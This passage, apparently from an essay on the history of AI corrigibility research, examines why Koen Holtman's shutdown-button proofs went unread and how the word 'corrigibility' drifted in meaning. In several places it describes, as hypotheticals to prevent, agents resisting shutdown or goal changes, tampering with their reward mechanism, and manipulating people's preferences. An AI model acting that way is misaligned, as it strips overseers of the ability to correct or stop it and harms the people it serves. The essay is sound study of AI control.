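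Harms also apologised to Carey and Everitt, whose paper he had only recently heard of and hadn't had time to read closely. That paper had passed peer review, and Everitt had been publishing on the subject since 2016. Because their paper was overlooked too, it is hard to blame the neglect of Holtman's work on his lack of standing.

### A word with too many meanings

Holtman had noticed in 2019 that he and his readers were talking about different things. In the discussion of his announcement, he distinguished "button-corrigibility", the subject of the 2015 paper and his own, from "preference-learner-corrigibility", in which an agent keeps improving its understanding of what people want. An agent that learns preferences badly may drift away from human values. But even an agent that learns them very well may decide that its task would be easier if everyone were addicted to a drug, since their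 preferences would then be simple to model and satisfy. A button is meant to let people stop such an agent.

His 2021 survey went further. Soares and colleagues had offered their requirements as an open list. An agent that failed one of them was not corrigible, but an agent that met them all might not be corrigible either. Other people then added requirements, some of which looked nothing like the originals. Holtman sorted the results into these main kinds:

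- The agent does not resist being shut down.
- The agent does not resist changes to its goal.
- The agent actively helps people improve its goal.
- People stay in control of the goal that shows in the agent's behaviour, whatever goal its builders wrote into it.

An agent can have some of these properties without the others. It might ask questions that help its owners work out what they want, but still refuse every update to its own goal. Corrigibility can also conflict with safety. An agent that never resists shutdown won't prevent someone from pressing the button by accident, even when stopping at that moment is dangerous.

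In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise a reward signal, and the builders' goal can differ from the goal that shows in the agent's behaviour. We could say that the agent has one fixed goal, a high signal. Nobody would ever need to change that goal, so the problem of corrigibility would disappear. Or we could say that the agent's real goal lies in the mechanism that produces the signal. The problem would then be worse, because the agent would have a motive to tamper with the mechanism.

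Active help is also hard to measure. Researchers often judge a learning system by how quickly its goal approaches the goal of the people it serves, but an agent that manipulated people into wanting whatever it was already doing would score very well.

Holtman's main example of the drift was a 2017 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It has the same title as the 2015 paper, but its new requirements all seem to be about active assistance, and none resembles the paper's rules for the shutdown button. Holtman called this drift "linguistic entropy" and gave up fighting it.

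The researchers who wrote about corrigibility in 2015 did not agree on the word's meaning either. An agent that expects its goal to change may increase its compensation by altering how it estimates probabilities. In a post on what he called "double corrigibility", Armstrong proposed a second compensation to cancel this gain. A MIRI researcher who had helped to introduce the word replied that Armstrong was misusing it, because MIRI used "corrigibility" for the broad, vague problem and "utility indifference" for one attempt to solve it. *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* also begins by noting that people in AI alignment use "corrigible" in many ways, and then adopts the meaning from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky.

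Even a sound proof about indifference could not be a proof of corrigibility by the MIRI researcher's standard. This explains much of the argument over Holtman's abstract. Holtman had assumed that readers, like him, would connect the word "corrigibility" with the 2015 list.

The drift in the meaning of "corrigibility" may also have made Holtman's two more accessible papers harder to find. To avoid confusion, he used the word in them as little as possible, mostly as a keyword in the discussion of related work, and it appears in neither title. Someone looking for solutions to corrigibility would more easily have found the 2019 paper, which he advised people not to read first, "or maybe even at all".

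### Which explanations does the evidence support?

The shift towards trained systems is the explanation with the broadest support, because readers repeatedly gave it as their reason. A reader who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* raised it in 2019, and Turner did so in 2021. The reader in the prize discussion thought the hard part was how training produces a model, and that a good theoretical utility function was neither sufficient nor strictly necessary. Harms made the same criticism of the 2015 paper, whose explicit utility function reminded him of an older style of AI. People who think this way have little reason to check a proof, because even a flawless one would change little for them. Holtman answered that most learning algorithms that plan with a model of the world come close to his counterfactual planner, but he hadn't written a paper making this case.

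There is also good evidence that people thought the 2015 paper had already settled the matter. The 2023 commenter and johnswentworth both took the resemblance between Holtman's work and that paper as a sign that his work had probably failed, Harms dismissed the whole method, and the reader in the prize discussion believed in impossibility results that don't exist. This explains why people who opened Holtman's paper stopped reading early, but not why Yudkowsky and johnswentworth had never heard of it.

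The difficulty of the mathematics was probably not the main reason. Holtman at first deliberately avoided the usual notation for conditional probability, partly because he suspected that it had held back earlier work on these methods. One reader found equations on page 9 hard to follow because the subscripts were badly garbled, but praised the writing as clear and concrete. Holtman's later papers should have been easier to read, since he returned to the standard notation in 2020 and used diagrams in 2021, but by his own account people neglected those papers too.

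Turner said the abstract made him hesitate to read on. There is no sign that it had this effect later, and its bold claims may have attracted the person who asked for a summary in 2023.

The idea that Holtman's outsider status hurt him is conjecture. Nobody in these exchanges mentions it, and the replies to his first post were friendly and detailed. He may have lacked colleagues who would pass his work on, but such connections didn't guarantee readers. johnswentworth's proposal resembles the causal indifference that Carey and Everitt had analysed the year before, but he doesn't cite their paper, and Everitt pointed it out in the comments.

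Holtman's own theory, that MIRI had taught people to expect perfect safety from mathematics, is also a guess. It fits the tone of some replies. But Turner objected mainly to the wording, and the reader in the prize discussion would have welcomed a solution to just the toy problem.

A simpler cause may be that hardly anyone works on corrigibility. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, Harms said that effectively nobody was working on it full-time. Holtman had moved into AI standards and policy, so the person best placed to explain the proofs was no longer promoting them.

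Each sceptic's choice was reasonable. The claims were large, the best-known method of this kind had failed, and even a correct result might not have applied to the systems they cared about. Their suspicion about sub-agents was also sound, and johnswentworth reached it in only an hour. But a reader who judges a design by its resemblance to an earlier failure can't tell which faults it still has. The 2023 commenter missed the fix for the bad bets in this way, and johnswentworth looked for an error in a proof when the gap was that the proof didn't cover other machines.
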